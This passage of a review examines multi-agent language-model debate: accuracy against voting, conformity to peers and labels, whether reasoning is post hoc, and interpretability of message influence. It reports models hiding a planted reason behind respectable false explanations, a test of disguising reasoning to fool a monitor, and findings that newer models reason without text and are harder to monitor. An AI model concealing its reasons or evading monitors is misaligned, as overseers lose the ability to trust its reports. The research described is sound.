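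The paper tested panels of four slightly altered copies of one model. In one test of Qwen3-4B on 300 questions, at least one copy started with the correct answer on 84.0 per cent, but the first vote was right on only 72.3 per cent. Five rounds of discussion raised that to 76.3 per cent by turning some correct minority answers into the panel's choice. On all the remaining questions, no copy had the correct answer by the end, even where at least one had started with it.

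Across four panels and five benchmarks, accuracy was 76.5 per cent when a judge model broke ties among the first answers, and 78.5 per cent when it broke ties after three rounds of discussion. The judge can't account for the two extra points because it broke ties in both cases, but letting the agents reconsider their answers without seeing any messages might. In the paper's main comparison, ordinary debate among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for a vote among 20 answers. But 2.5 points of that 3.2-point difference come from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate produced 12 more correct answers.

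The best evidence that agents can respond to the merits of an argument comes from a test in which the candidate answers stayed fixed. The researchers removed every stated answer from correct and incorrect reasoning, matched the two for length, and showed them to an agent. The correct reasoning made the agent more favourable to the correct answer in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The counting model leaves out this effect, which gives debate a way to improve on a vote. The researchers still conclude that debate is not better in general. It lowered one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark even though correct minority answers were available.

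### Agreement and independence

Batra and colleagues added the reflection control that most comparisons lack. They used 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Three copies of an open model each answered a question, then debated it for three rounds. In the control, the copies went through the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. They ran both conditions with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and also examined when and why individual agents switch answers.

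Debate improved on the first vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 for Llama, though Llama's gain could be due to chance. Llama did better with debate than with reflection, mainly because reconsidering alone had made it worse. For Qwen and Gemma, the comparison with reflection was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the messages or the extra rounds produced their small gains.

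Debate had a clearer effect on agreement. All three agents settled on the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. When two agents with the same wrong answer persuade the third, the verdict doesn't change, but the log now ends in unanimous agreement. A reader will probably find that log more convincing, although the panel is no more likely to be right.

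Batra and colleagues also looked at panels that first split two to one and later became unanimous. In 73 to 83 per cent of these, depending on the model, the final answer was the initial majority's. The loan panel, where B alone refused the loan at first and the other two agents came to agree, belongs with the other 17 to 27 per cent. Such reversals were more common than in Kalven and Zeisel's juries, but one dissenter is a much larger share of a panel of three than of a jury of twelve.

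To measure how much the agents' final votes depend on one another, Batra and colleagues calculated the number of effective independent voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question. The three agents count as three voters if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), as 1.5 voters if ρ is 0.5, and as one voter if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1).

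On questions where the agents disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate reduced them to between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9. Twelve rounds of reflection left 1.70 to 2.10 effective voters. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 per cent of these panels were unanimous under debate, compared with about 36 per cent under reflection.

A figure close to 1 means that the second and third final votes add almost no evidence to the first. The verdict may still draw on more than one agent's opinion. Three experts who pooled everything they knew and then agreed would also count as one effective voter, because they would be right or wrong together. Whether the shared answer combines three opinions or copies one depends on what happened earlier, and the small gains in accuracy suggest that the agents did little useful pooling.

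### Disagreement without a change of position

Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so researchers can only ask whether positions change. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had panels of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some panels consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some of models from different companies. Before each reply, the agent received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to test the other's position hard, or one that set no tone. Qian took five measurements from the same debates.

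| What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How far the agent said it agreed with the message it was answering | "Strongly agree" in 70.7 to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5 to 19.3% under hostile ones |
| How far an outside model thought the reply agreed | Same level as the agent's own label in 81.8 to 92.2% of replies |
| Whether the agent chose a different option after a turn | Yes in 4.1 to 5.2% of turns in two-agent debates |
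| How firmly the agent held its position, judged from the probabilities it gave to possible answers | Little change in the probability of the chosen option; one of two models endorsed its earlier reasons less after criticism |
| Whether the agent's last choice differed from its first | No in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons |

The tone instruction changed what the agents wrote far more than the discussion changed their choices. Much of the disagreement in the log was there because someone had asked for it, as with the agent told to act as a skeptic.

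Qian also forced disagreement by privately telling one agent to oppose the other's central claim. The share of the other agent's replies that expressed mild disagreement rose from 25.7 to 76.0 per cent, but that agent changed its choice in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without the instruction.

Explicit concessions were more informative. When an agent met mild disagreement and then said it strongly agreed with the criticism, it changed its choice every time in panels built from one model or one family, and 55 per cent of the time in mixed panels, though each kind of panel had only 16 to 20 such turns. Agents that answered mild disagreement with mild disagreement changed their choice at most 3.1 per cent of the time. An open concession in a log is therefore better evidence of a changed position than extensive argument is, though it doesn't show why the agent conceded.

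The high share of unchanged choices probably makes discussion look weaker than it is. Even with no tone instruction, agents strongly agreed with 65 to 92 per cent of the messages they answered, so many of them may have had no disagreement to resolve. The share of unchanged choices also describes individual agents, and one agent's switch can change a panel's verdict. But agents may change some of their choices just because they are asked again, and comparing first and last choices doesn't separate these changes from those due to the debate.

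Qian suggests that the agents rarely persuaded one another because they had the same prompt and nearly the same knowledge, and recommends giving them different information. Hidden-profile tasks do this, and the group can find the best answer only by pooling what its members know.

### Stubborn models and speaking order

Agents change their minds much more often when the cases are contested and the models differ. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, used the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs of models assigned blame by choosing one of five verdicts and discussed the case for up to four rounds if they disagreed.

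When both models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53 to 66 per cent of the dilemmas. On the rest, how often each model changed its verdict depended heavily on which models were involved. Against GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its first verdict in 28.2 per cent of all dilemmas, while GPT-4.1 did so in only 3.1 per cent. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6 per cent and Gemini in 41.2 per cent. Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts about equally often when paired with each other, at 34.1 and 33.3 per cent.

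These rates largely determine which model's first verdict prevailed. GPT-4.1 and Claude reached agreement after an initial disagreement on 24.5 per cent of the dilemmas. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on at most 3.1 per cent of the dilemmas, at least seven in eight of those agreements must have been on GPT-4.1's first verdict. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Gemini, the share was at least 97 per cent.

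When a pair's first answers disagree, the discussion settles the outcome. But someone who knew only that GPT-4.1 seldom switches to the other agent's answer could have predicted nearly all of these verdicts from the first round, without reading the arguments. This experiment had no reflection control either, so the agents might have made some of their revisions without the other agent's message.

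The format also mattered. In a second version, the models spoke in turn, and the later speaker read the earlier one's verdict before giving its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude did, and that the speaking order strongly affected their verdicts. GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict it had already given, but was easily influenced before giving one. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models favour answers they take to be their own.

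Speaking in turn also hides the influence from readers of the log. If C speaks after A and agrees, the log shows two matching first answers and no change of mind. The lender could mistake these for independent judgments and conclude that the discussion changed nothing, when A's message may have determined C's vote. To compare the verdict with the first answers in such a system, the lender would have to ask each agent separately before the discussion begins.

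## Does an agent settle its new answer before it writes its reasons?

When agent A switches from "approve" to "refuse", its second-round message usually gives its reasons first and its answer last. A may have been certain to refuse as soon as it read B's message, whatever it then wrote about the collateral, even though this order suggests that the reasons led it to refuse. Batra and colleagues used early readout to look for such early decisions in the same debates that they compared with reflection.

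### Stopping agents before they write

They collected every response in which an agent changed its answer from the previous round, both in debate and in the reflection control. They left out questions with numeric answers because the method needs a fixed list of options. They cut off the reasoning in each response after 0, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its length. At each point they added the opening of the line in which agents state their final answer, and recorded which option was the most probable next word. This readout counted as a match if it was the answer the agent had gone on to write. For comparison, they did the same with a sample of responses in which agents had kept their answers.

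| Readouts that matched the agent's eventual answer (%) | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers in debate, nothing written | 65.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| Changed answers in reflection, nothing written | 22.3 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| Changed answers in debate, all reasoning written | 94.1 | 86.8 | 97.0 |
| Changed answers in reflection, all reasoning written | 88.8 | 92.4 | 98.1 |
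| Unchanged answers, nothing written | 99 | 97 | 99 |

In debate, about half to two thirds of the new answers were already readable after the agent had read what its peers wrote but before it wrote anything itself. Some questions produce many more changes than others, so Batra and colleagues also compared the two conditions question by question. Early matches were more common in debate on 87 per cent of the questions compared for Qwen and 86 per cent for Gemma, but on only 64 per cent for Llama.

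The two procedures would be expected to differ in this way. In reflection, an agent reads nothing new except a request to think again. Its old answer is usually still the most probable one before it writes, so if its answer changes, the change has to arise during the writing, which involves random sampling. In debate, the agent reads new material before it starts writing.

Batra and colleagues conclude that in many debate turns the reasoning seems to "elaborate a decision that has already been selected", which is a fair summary for Qwen. In the caption of their main chart, they make the stronger claim that debate settles the answer before it produces the argument. This goes too far, because about a third of Qwen's changed answers and half of Gemma's did not match the early readout.

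The reasoning did not cause all of those mismatches. Even when taken after the full reasoning, the readout missed between 3 and 13 per cent of the changed answers in debate. One likely cause is that agents in the debates chose their words partly at random, while the readout always takes the most probable option.

### Filler and borrowed reasoning

A model that has to answer at once might give a different answer just because there is so little text between the question and the reply. Batra and colleagues tested this on Qwen by repeating the sentence "Let me work through this carefully" until the filler was as long as the missing reasoning. The readout still matched 62.9 per cent of changed answers in debate and 15.6 per cent in reflection, so the extra length made little difference.

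As a second control, the researchers inserted reasoning that Qwen had written about another question in the same subject area. The gap between debate and reflection fell from 43.1 percentage points to 4.6. They take this to show that text that only looks like reasoning does not preserve the effect.

Matches fell from 65.4 to 52.6 per cent in debate but rose from 22.3 to 48.0 per cent in reflection, so reflection accounts for two thirds of the narrowing between the two. Oddly, in reflection, reasoning about the wrong question made the readout a better predictor of the agent's new answer.

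Borrowed text can't have contained the agent's reasons for changing its mind. A more likely explanation is that most questions in the benchmark have only two options, such as yes and no, or comply and refuse. If an agent switched between them, any readout that differs from the old answer matches the new one, and random guessing would match it half the time. The irrelevant reasoning probably weakened the old answer's influence and left the readout close to guessing in both conditions.

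The same arithmetic applies to the main results, where Gemma's 48.5 per cent and Llama's 52.4 per cent are about what random guessing would score on questions with two options. Both are well above the figures for reflection, so the other agents' messages had clearly weakened the readers' preference for their old answers before they wrote anything. But many of those readers may have been undecided at that point. The readout records only the leading option, so a lead of 51 to 49 counts the same as one of 99 to 1. The probabilities would show how many early answers were firm.

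### Predictable answers and post hoc reasons

Even if an agent's early answer was firm, its reasoning was not necessarily post hoc. A match between the early and final answers shows only that the final answer was predictable. A chess player may see a good move at once, spend five minutes checking it and then play it. The player would have named the same move at the start, but would have dropped it if they had found a blunder while checking.

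An agent that leans towards a new answer before writing its reasons usually seems to end with a new answer. If agents often went back to the old answer while writing, many of the responses in which they kept their answers would have shown a new one at the early readout. Only 1 to 3 per cent did. For a rough estimate, suppose that Qwen changes its answer in 100 of 1,000 debate responses (an invented share). The early readout would show the new answer in about 65 of those 100. It would also show a new answer in about 9 of the 900 responses in which Qwen kept its old one. Qwen would therefore end with a new answer about seven times in eight when it leaned towards one before writing.

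So the written reasoning seldom reversed a switch in these debates. It may have been unable to, or it may have been able to but nearly always supported the answer the agent was already leaning towards. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. The borrowed reasoning happened to provide a limited test of this. It reduced Qwen's early matches in debate by 12.8 points, compared with 2.5 for filler of the same length, so at least some of the early answers changed in response to the text that followed.

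The experiment also covered a limited range of problems and models. It excluded questions with numeric answers, such as the gem-counting sum, where written working is most likely to affect the answer. Many of the remaining questions are short moral and safety questions that an agent can answer immediately. The three models had 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Batra and colleagues do not claim that their effect sizes carry over to other models or tasks.

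A paragraph written too late to cause A's change of answer could still describe that change correctly, if B's point about the collateral caused it.

### Planting a thought in the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, provide the kind of test that early readout lacks. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and chose 50 questions for which one item almost always appeared. Einstein was in more than 99 per cent of the lists of scientists. They then inserted a first-person thought at the start of the model's private reasoning and let the model continue as if it had written the thought itself. Some of these thoughts gave an absurd reason for leaving the item out, such as that Einstein is a human and the model hates humans. Others gave a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific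 groups have co-opted his name.

| Lists that still contained the expected item (%) | No planted thought | Absurd reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

Before the model wrote any reasoning, anyone could have predicted that Einstein would be on the list and been right more than 99% of the time. Yet one planted sentence was usually enough to remove him. An answer can therefore be almost perfectly predictable and still depend on the reasoning the model writes before giving it, so being able to read an answer early doesn't show that the reasoning is post hoc.

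Still, each planted sentence was partly an instruction to avoid a particular item, and models follow instructions readily. The lists were also matters of taste. When Han and colleagues planted flawed arguments in front of problems with right answers, some models dropped the arguments without comment. Written reasoning probably affects an answer most when the model has no other way to reach it. Hao and colleagues show that reasoning can steer an answer, but leave open how often a model's unplanted reasoning does so.

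They also asked each model why it had not mentioned Einstein. An answer counted as disclosure if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. When the planted reason was absurd, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 17.9 per cent. The models usually gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting a diversity of fields or giving priority to people whose work fell mainly within the century.

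With mild reasons, the results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-235B disclosed the planted reason 70.9 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35.3 per cent and Qwen3-8B 14.2 per cent. DeepSeek's figure is probably too low, because the researchers report follow-up answers for every run with a planted thought, including the 43.6 per cent of DeepSeek's mild-reason runs in which the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. If none of those runs counted as disclosure, DeepSeek's rate among the lists that did omit the item was about 63 per cent. The same correction raises its rate for absurd reasons only from 5 to 7 per cent, so it rarely disclosed those even when it left the item out.

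*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to a common test in which researchers slip a hint into a question and call the model's reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. The paper argues that this confuses leaving something out with getting it wrong, since no short narrative can include everything a model computes. The objection is strong against many hint experiments but weaker against this one, because the cause here was a plain sentence in the model's own reasoning. When the researchers asked about it directly, the models often gave a different reason.

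Unlike the split-brain patient P.S., these models seem to have had access to the true reason. In one of the replies that did disclose it, the model described an emotionally charged instruction in a private section that the user couldn't see, so it had access to the planted text in at least that run. That makes many of the false explanations look less like confabulation and more like tact or concealment. Hao and colleagues lean towards concealment, because activation patterns they associate with flattery and deception were strong while the models made up their explanations. Such patterns are hard to interpret, though. Batra and colleagues found that patterns fitted to randomly shuffled labels could still separate moral questions from factual ones in their debates, because the activations varied so much with the topic.

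When a panel's agents reason privately, the transcript leaves out the reasoning in which Hao and colleagues found the causal influence and keeps the kind of text in which they found the false reasons. Proof that a model's chain of thought drives its answers would therefore not, by itself, make its messages to other agents more trustworthy.

### Problems that need the writing

Written reasoning is most likely to have caused an answer when the model could not have reached that answer without it. A language model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces each word. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, passes the text through 32 layers. If a problem takes more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

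METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind experiment that supports this. The researchers gave a model a difficult question in biology, chemistry or physics and told it to solve the problem while making its reasoning look like it was about one of the other subjects. A second model then judged how likely it was that the first had disguised its reasoning. Without help, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to fool it. They needed the real reasoning to solve the problem, so it was hard to keep out of the text.

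According to METR, the Google DeepMind paper shows that reasoning is more faithful when the task requires reasoning. This helps explain why earlier tests found so much unfaithful reasoning. A model can pick up a simple pattern, such as the fixed position of the right answers in Turpin's experiment, without writing anything. Its written reasoning may omit small influences like this even when it clearly shows the main steps in solving the problem.

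*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between what steps a model took and why it gave the answer it did. Suppose agent A has to work out from a dozen documents how much of the loan the collateral would cover. A may need to write out the sums, and the text would then be good evidence of how it reached its figure. But A also has to choose between a cautious valuation and a generous one. An instruction to be sceptical could decide that choice instantly, and the sums would look just as thorough either way.

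*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that harder decisions produce better evidence. In the study, language models played poker and had to write down their reasons before each action. The researchers used fixed rules and a judge model to check those reasons against the action and against facts such as the odds and the strength of the hand. Most explanations passed before the shared cards were dealt, when there was little to consider. As decisions became more complex later on, more explanations contained contradictions or implausible justifications, and the researchers classed these as rationalised.

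But this check tests consistency, and a wrong reason can still cause a decision. A player who miscalculates the odds, writes down the wrong figure and folds because of it has accurately explained a bad decision. The audit would score the explanation lower for contradicting the real odds, but it can't show whether the player would have folded without writing anything. The poker results do show that writing an explanation before acting doesn't guarantee that it is sound, and that readers should expect more faulty reasons in complicated cases, whether or not those reasons affected the decision.

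### Newer models need to write less

Models need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems than before. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do when they have to answer immediately, using 43 benchmarks and rating difficulty by how long a person typically needs. GPT-5.5 got half the answers right on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models could answer at that rate had doubled about once a year since 2019.

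GPT-6 Astra then broke the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its limit on the same tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly every task in the collection, so few are left to show where it fails. Its gains were especially clear on tasks that take many successive steps, for which models used to need written working.

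Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide similar evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing out its working. No model the institute had tested before could do this with problems that take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

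OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) finds that models are better at reasoning without text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help. Astra may use one such design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that sends the text through the same layers several times before producing a word. That would let it take more successive steps without writing anything. If better text prediction is a cause, ordinary progress in training will keep reducing the need for written reasoning, even if nobody tries to hide anything.

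None of these measurements comes from a debate, and a model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may still be influenced by what it writes. The models in Hao and colleagues' experiment could list famous scientists without any reasoning, yet they still followed the planted thought. When an older model answered a long problem correctly, that was evidence that it had used its written steps. The newer results make that inference unreliable for Astra, which could have reached the same answer through calculation that left no trace in the text.

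Debate weakens the guarantee further because only one agent on a panel needs to write out the calculation. In the gem problem, Agent 1 could get the correct total from Agent 2's working without doing any of its own. On a problem that is hard for an agent, the reasons it writes in the first round should therefore cause its answer more often than those it writes after reading another agent's solution. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and Batra and colleagues' readout couldn't, since it excluded numeric answers.

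The lender's two-condition rule is simple enough for any current model to apply without writing out its reasoning. Finding the facts the rule depends on may be harder. If an applicant's income comes from one employer, an agent can probably see that it is stable while reading the file, and its paragraph about income may have contributed nothing to the decision. If the income comes from several years of irregular invoices in three currencies, a weaker model will have to add them up in writing. To find out which applications require written reasoning, the lender can have each agent judge them twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once immediately. The writing affects the decision on applications where the two answers regularly differ. If the answers agree, the lender would have to edit the reasoning to learn whether it could have changed the result.

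## What in another agent's message moves the reader?

If agent A leans towards "refuse" right after reading B's message, at least three things could have caused the shift: the prompt's request to think again, the word "refuse" in the message, and the message's argument that the collateral was weak. The log looks the same in each case, with B's paragraph followed by A's change of answer.

### Asking again, showing the choice, showing the argument

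Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured the three separately. (They are a different team from the Hao and colleagues who planted thoughts in models' reasoning.) Five copies of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer. In the first it only reconsidered, in the second it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

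The agents changed 37.0 per cent of their answers when they only reconsidered, 46.9 per cent when they saw the others' choices, and 50.6 per cent when they also saw the reasoning. The rate from reconsidering alone was nearly three-quarters of the rate with both choices and reasoning, so a reader who credited every change in a log to discussion would greatly overstate its effect.

Hao and colleagues also sorted the 5,200 cases (one agent on one question) by the least it took to change the answer.

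| What it took to change the agent's answer | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 37 |
| Seeing the others' choices | 960 | 18 |
| Reading their reasoning | 487 | 9 |
| Nothing changed it | 1,687 | 32 |
| Other patterns | 143 | 3 |

The shares for choices and reasoning are probably too high. The model was called only once per condition, so an agent that changes its answer a third of the time when re-asked could keep its answer in one condition and change it in another by chance. The differences between the overall rates, about 10 points for choices and 4 for reasoning, avoid this problem. But they may be too low, because a message can also stop an agent from changing its answer. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent of its answers when merely re-asked, but 47.8 per cent when it saw its peers' choices.

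The effect of re-asking depends heavily on the model and the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9 per cent of its answers. In a separate test on hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when told to "answer again" and 16.7 per cent when told to "reconsider". Readers can't see this cause of changed answers in a log that omits the instructions.

The number of peers on each side mattered a great deal even when the peers gave no arguments. Hao and colleagues showed four made-up peer choices to agents that had answered wrongly and kept their answer when asked again. When none of the four choices was correct, 5.6 per cent of the agents ended with the right answer. This rose to 14.0 per cent with one correct choice, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three.

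### An answer without a speaker

An agent that sees a colleague's choice learns both the answer and that a colleague gave it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested the effect of an answer without attributing it to a colleague. Six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read inserted text and immediately answered again. The text usually asserted a wrong answer six times. The measure was how many initially correct answers the models abandoned.

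| Inserted text | Correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| "The answer is X", with no speaker | 66.5 |
| The same line from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4 |
| The same line from a panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

Most of the effect occurred even without a speaker. But not just any answer-like text could produce it, because the models lost only 15.2 per cent of their correct answers when the text asserted an option that did not exist. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and that labels change how much weight they give it.

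An unattributed line stating the answer might look like an answer key, unlike a colleague's opinion. The models were also all small and could not reason before their second answer. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested also conformed to other participants. These models moved readily towards answers close to their own and hardly at all towards distant ones, and ten participants often swayed them no more than five did.

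### How much the reasoning adds

Batra and colleagues split real debate messages into answer and reasoning. They measured the effect of each part with the adoption margin, which compares the probability an agent gives to a disagreeing peer's answer with the probability it gives to its own previous answer:

adoption margin = log P(peer's answer) − log P(own answer)

The margin is zero when the agent finds the two equally likely, and it rises as the agent moves towards the peer. The researchers measured it by early readout, before the agent wrote anything. To subtract the effect of being asked again, they compared each version of the message with the prompt from their reflection control.

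On Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's final answer alone raised the margin by 0.59 and the reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, which is 69 per cent of the sum of the two. Suppose A has only two options and gives "approve" a probability of 80 per cent and "refuse" 20 per cent. With shifts of this size, seeing only the answer would raise "refuse" to 31 per cent, and seeing only the reasoning would raise it to 48 per cent. The full message raised the margin by 1.95, which would raise "refuse" to 64 per cent and change A's answer.

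The share was similar for knowledge, safety and moral questions, at 66, 72 and 70 per cent. It was 60 per cent for Gemma 4 E4B over all questions and 66 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on moral ones. The way the two parts combined varied more between models. On Qwen, their separate effects added up to almost exactly the effect of the full message. The full message had a larger effect than that sum on Llama and a smaller one on Gemma, as happens when either part can partly substitute for the other. The effect can therefore be divided between the two parts most clearly on Qwen.

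These results seem to conflict with those of Hao and colleagues, who found that reasoning changed few answers once agents had seen the choices. One reason may be that Batra and colleagues removed only the line stating the final answer. A can still infer B's decision from a paragraph explaining why the collateral is too weak to meet the lender's rule, so the 69 per cent probably includes some of the effect of knowing B's choice. Hao and colleagues measured only what the reasoning added for readers who already knew the choices. The two teams also used different models, and Hao and colleagues counted changed answers, while Batra and colleagues measured shifts that often leave the answer the same.

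But the argument itself probably has some effect. In the test from *When Debate Helps* that removed every stated answer from the reasoning, correct reasoning still moved agents towards the correct answer.

### Whose message it is

A debate prompt labels one earlier response as the agent's own. Batra and colleagues swapped that response with a disagreeing peer's, so each appeared under the other's label. They separately varied the position in the prompt of the response labelled as the agent's own. In another experiment, they described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

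| Shift in the adoption margin | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the peer's text as the agent's own | 0.749 | 1.086 | 1.302 |
| Moving the text within the prompt | −0.019 | 0.024 | −0.032 |
| Strong instead of poor track record | 0.560 | 0.876 | 1.905 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.793 |

The label had 39 to 45 times as much effect as the position, mainly because position had almost no effect. The shifts themselves are more informative than this ratio. Relabelling the same words multiplied the odds of the peer's answer, relative to the agent's own, by 2.1 to 3.7. Kumaran and colleagues report results in the same direction.

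Choi, Zhu and Li, who also devised the counting model of debate, describe this kind of influence formally in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025). They compare how often an agent that disagrees with a peer adopts the peer's answer with how often it keeps its own. The gap between these rates is the sum of one term that reflects what the agent believes about the two answers and another that reflects only the labels "self" and "peer".

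Track record influenced all three models more than professional status did, although status also had a considerable effect on Gemma. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. It is sensible to give more weight to a source that has been right before, so not every effect of a label is a bias. But the descriptions were untested claims in a prompt. If the lender introduced B as an agent with an excellent record on property loans, A might defer to B whether or not the claim was true.

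### Whether a reader of the log would notice

A transcript normally shows who wrote each message, but not how much the author's name influenced the agent reading it. If the description of B's record is in A's instructions, the transcript omits that too, and someone reading the transcript has to rely on A to mention it.

Hu and Qu's models almost never mentioned such causes. When a model dropped a correct answer, the researchers asked it to justify the new one, and another model classified the 3,578 justifications. Where the inserted text had no speaker, 95.0 per cent of justifications cited the subject matter of the question and only 1.4 per cent mentioned that the model had reconsidered. Yet the models dropped 66.5 per cent of their correct answers after this text, compared with only about 10 per cent after a request to double-check, so the inserted text caused most of these changes.

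When the wrong answer came from a panel of experts, 76.4 per cent of justifications still cited only the subject matter. Another 22.5 per cent appealed to other people or to a consensus. Hu and Qu class these appeals as invented, but some may have been accurate, because the prompt had quoted a panel. They treat this test as exploratory. The models also answered without writing any reasoning and explained their answers only when asked. Ericsson and Simon trusted this sort of report least.

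An argument can also affect the reader without changing its answer, and the log may not show that effect. Qian asked models how far they still endorsed their own earlier statement after reading either a peer's criticism or neutral filler of the same length. After criticism, the most likely rating from Qwen3.8-27B fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, although the model seldom changed its chosen option. A second model, Inkling, rarely lowered its rating. An agent like Qwen might change its answer after the next objection, and someone studying the log would attribute the whole change to that objection.

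### Tracing the message inside the reader

Researchers can also look for a message's influence in the model's computation. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier words while it processes later ones. Batra and colleagues blocked all attention to the disagreeing peers' messages and compared the result with that of replacing those messages with filler.

The block removed all of the messages' effect on Llama and Gemma. The calculated figures were 132 and 117 per cent, because blocking shifted the margin further than the filler did. This result is mostly a check that the method works, since these models cannot read a message except through attention. In Qwen, 24 of the 32 layers carry information forward in a running internal state that the block cannot reach, and the block removed only 80 per cent of the effect. An explanation of Qwen's decision based on attention alone would therefore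 miss about a fifth of the peers' influence.

The researchers also blocked attention only at the last position before the answer, where the model commits to an option. This removed less than half of the effect. Most of the influence had entered earlier, while the model processed the text between the messages and that position.

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, used activations to test whether a particular message had changed an agent's answer. They deleted or scrambled the message and checked whether the answer changed. They then repeated the run with the altered message, but replaced some of the agent's activations with those recorded when it read the original. If this restored the original answer, those activations were enough to carry the message's effect.

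They tried this on two-option questions that require facts from several passages. When a message had changed the answer, restoring the activations reproduced the changed answer 97.8 per cent of the time for Gemma 3 4B and 96.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Control activation changes, taken from another message about the same question and scaled to the same size, reproduced it 41.1 and 55.1 per cent of the time.

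The control figures are high partly because there were only two options, so any disturbance large enough to change the answer would produce the right one. The other message may also have supported the same answer. The gap of more than 40 points shows that much of what the researchers restored was specific to the original message. But few messages changed an answer. For Qwen3-4B, 5.7 per cent corrected an error and 1.2 per cent introduced one, or about 90 cases.

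Restoring activations recovered a far smaller share of changed answers on an artificial task in which several agents shared a passage supporting a wrong answer and another had evidence for the right one. It recovered 16.4 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, 4.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 1.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The control, which used activation changes from a run with sender and receiver exchanged, recovered almost none.

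The two tests differed in where the researchers restored the activations, which may explain much of the gap. On the passage questions, they restored them at the last position before the answer, when the model has nearly finished choosing, so copying its state comes close to copying the decision. On the artificial task, they restored activations in the fixed text after the message and let the model recompute its activations for the final words before its answer. The high figures show that the message had changed the agent's state by the time it answered, but they are weaker evidence of how the message did so.

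The restored activations also have to come from the reader. When Batra and colleagues wrote the sending agent's internal state directly into the reader in place of the message, they reproduced at most about 11 per cent of the message's effect.

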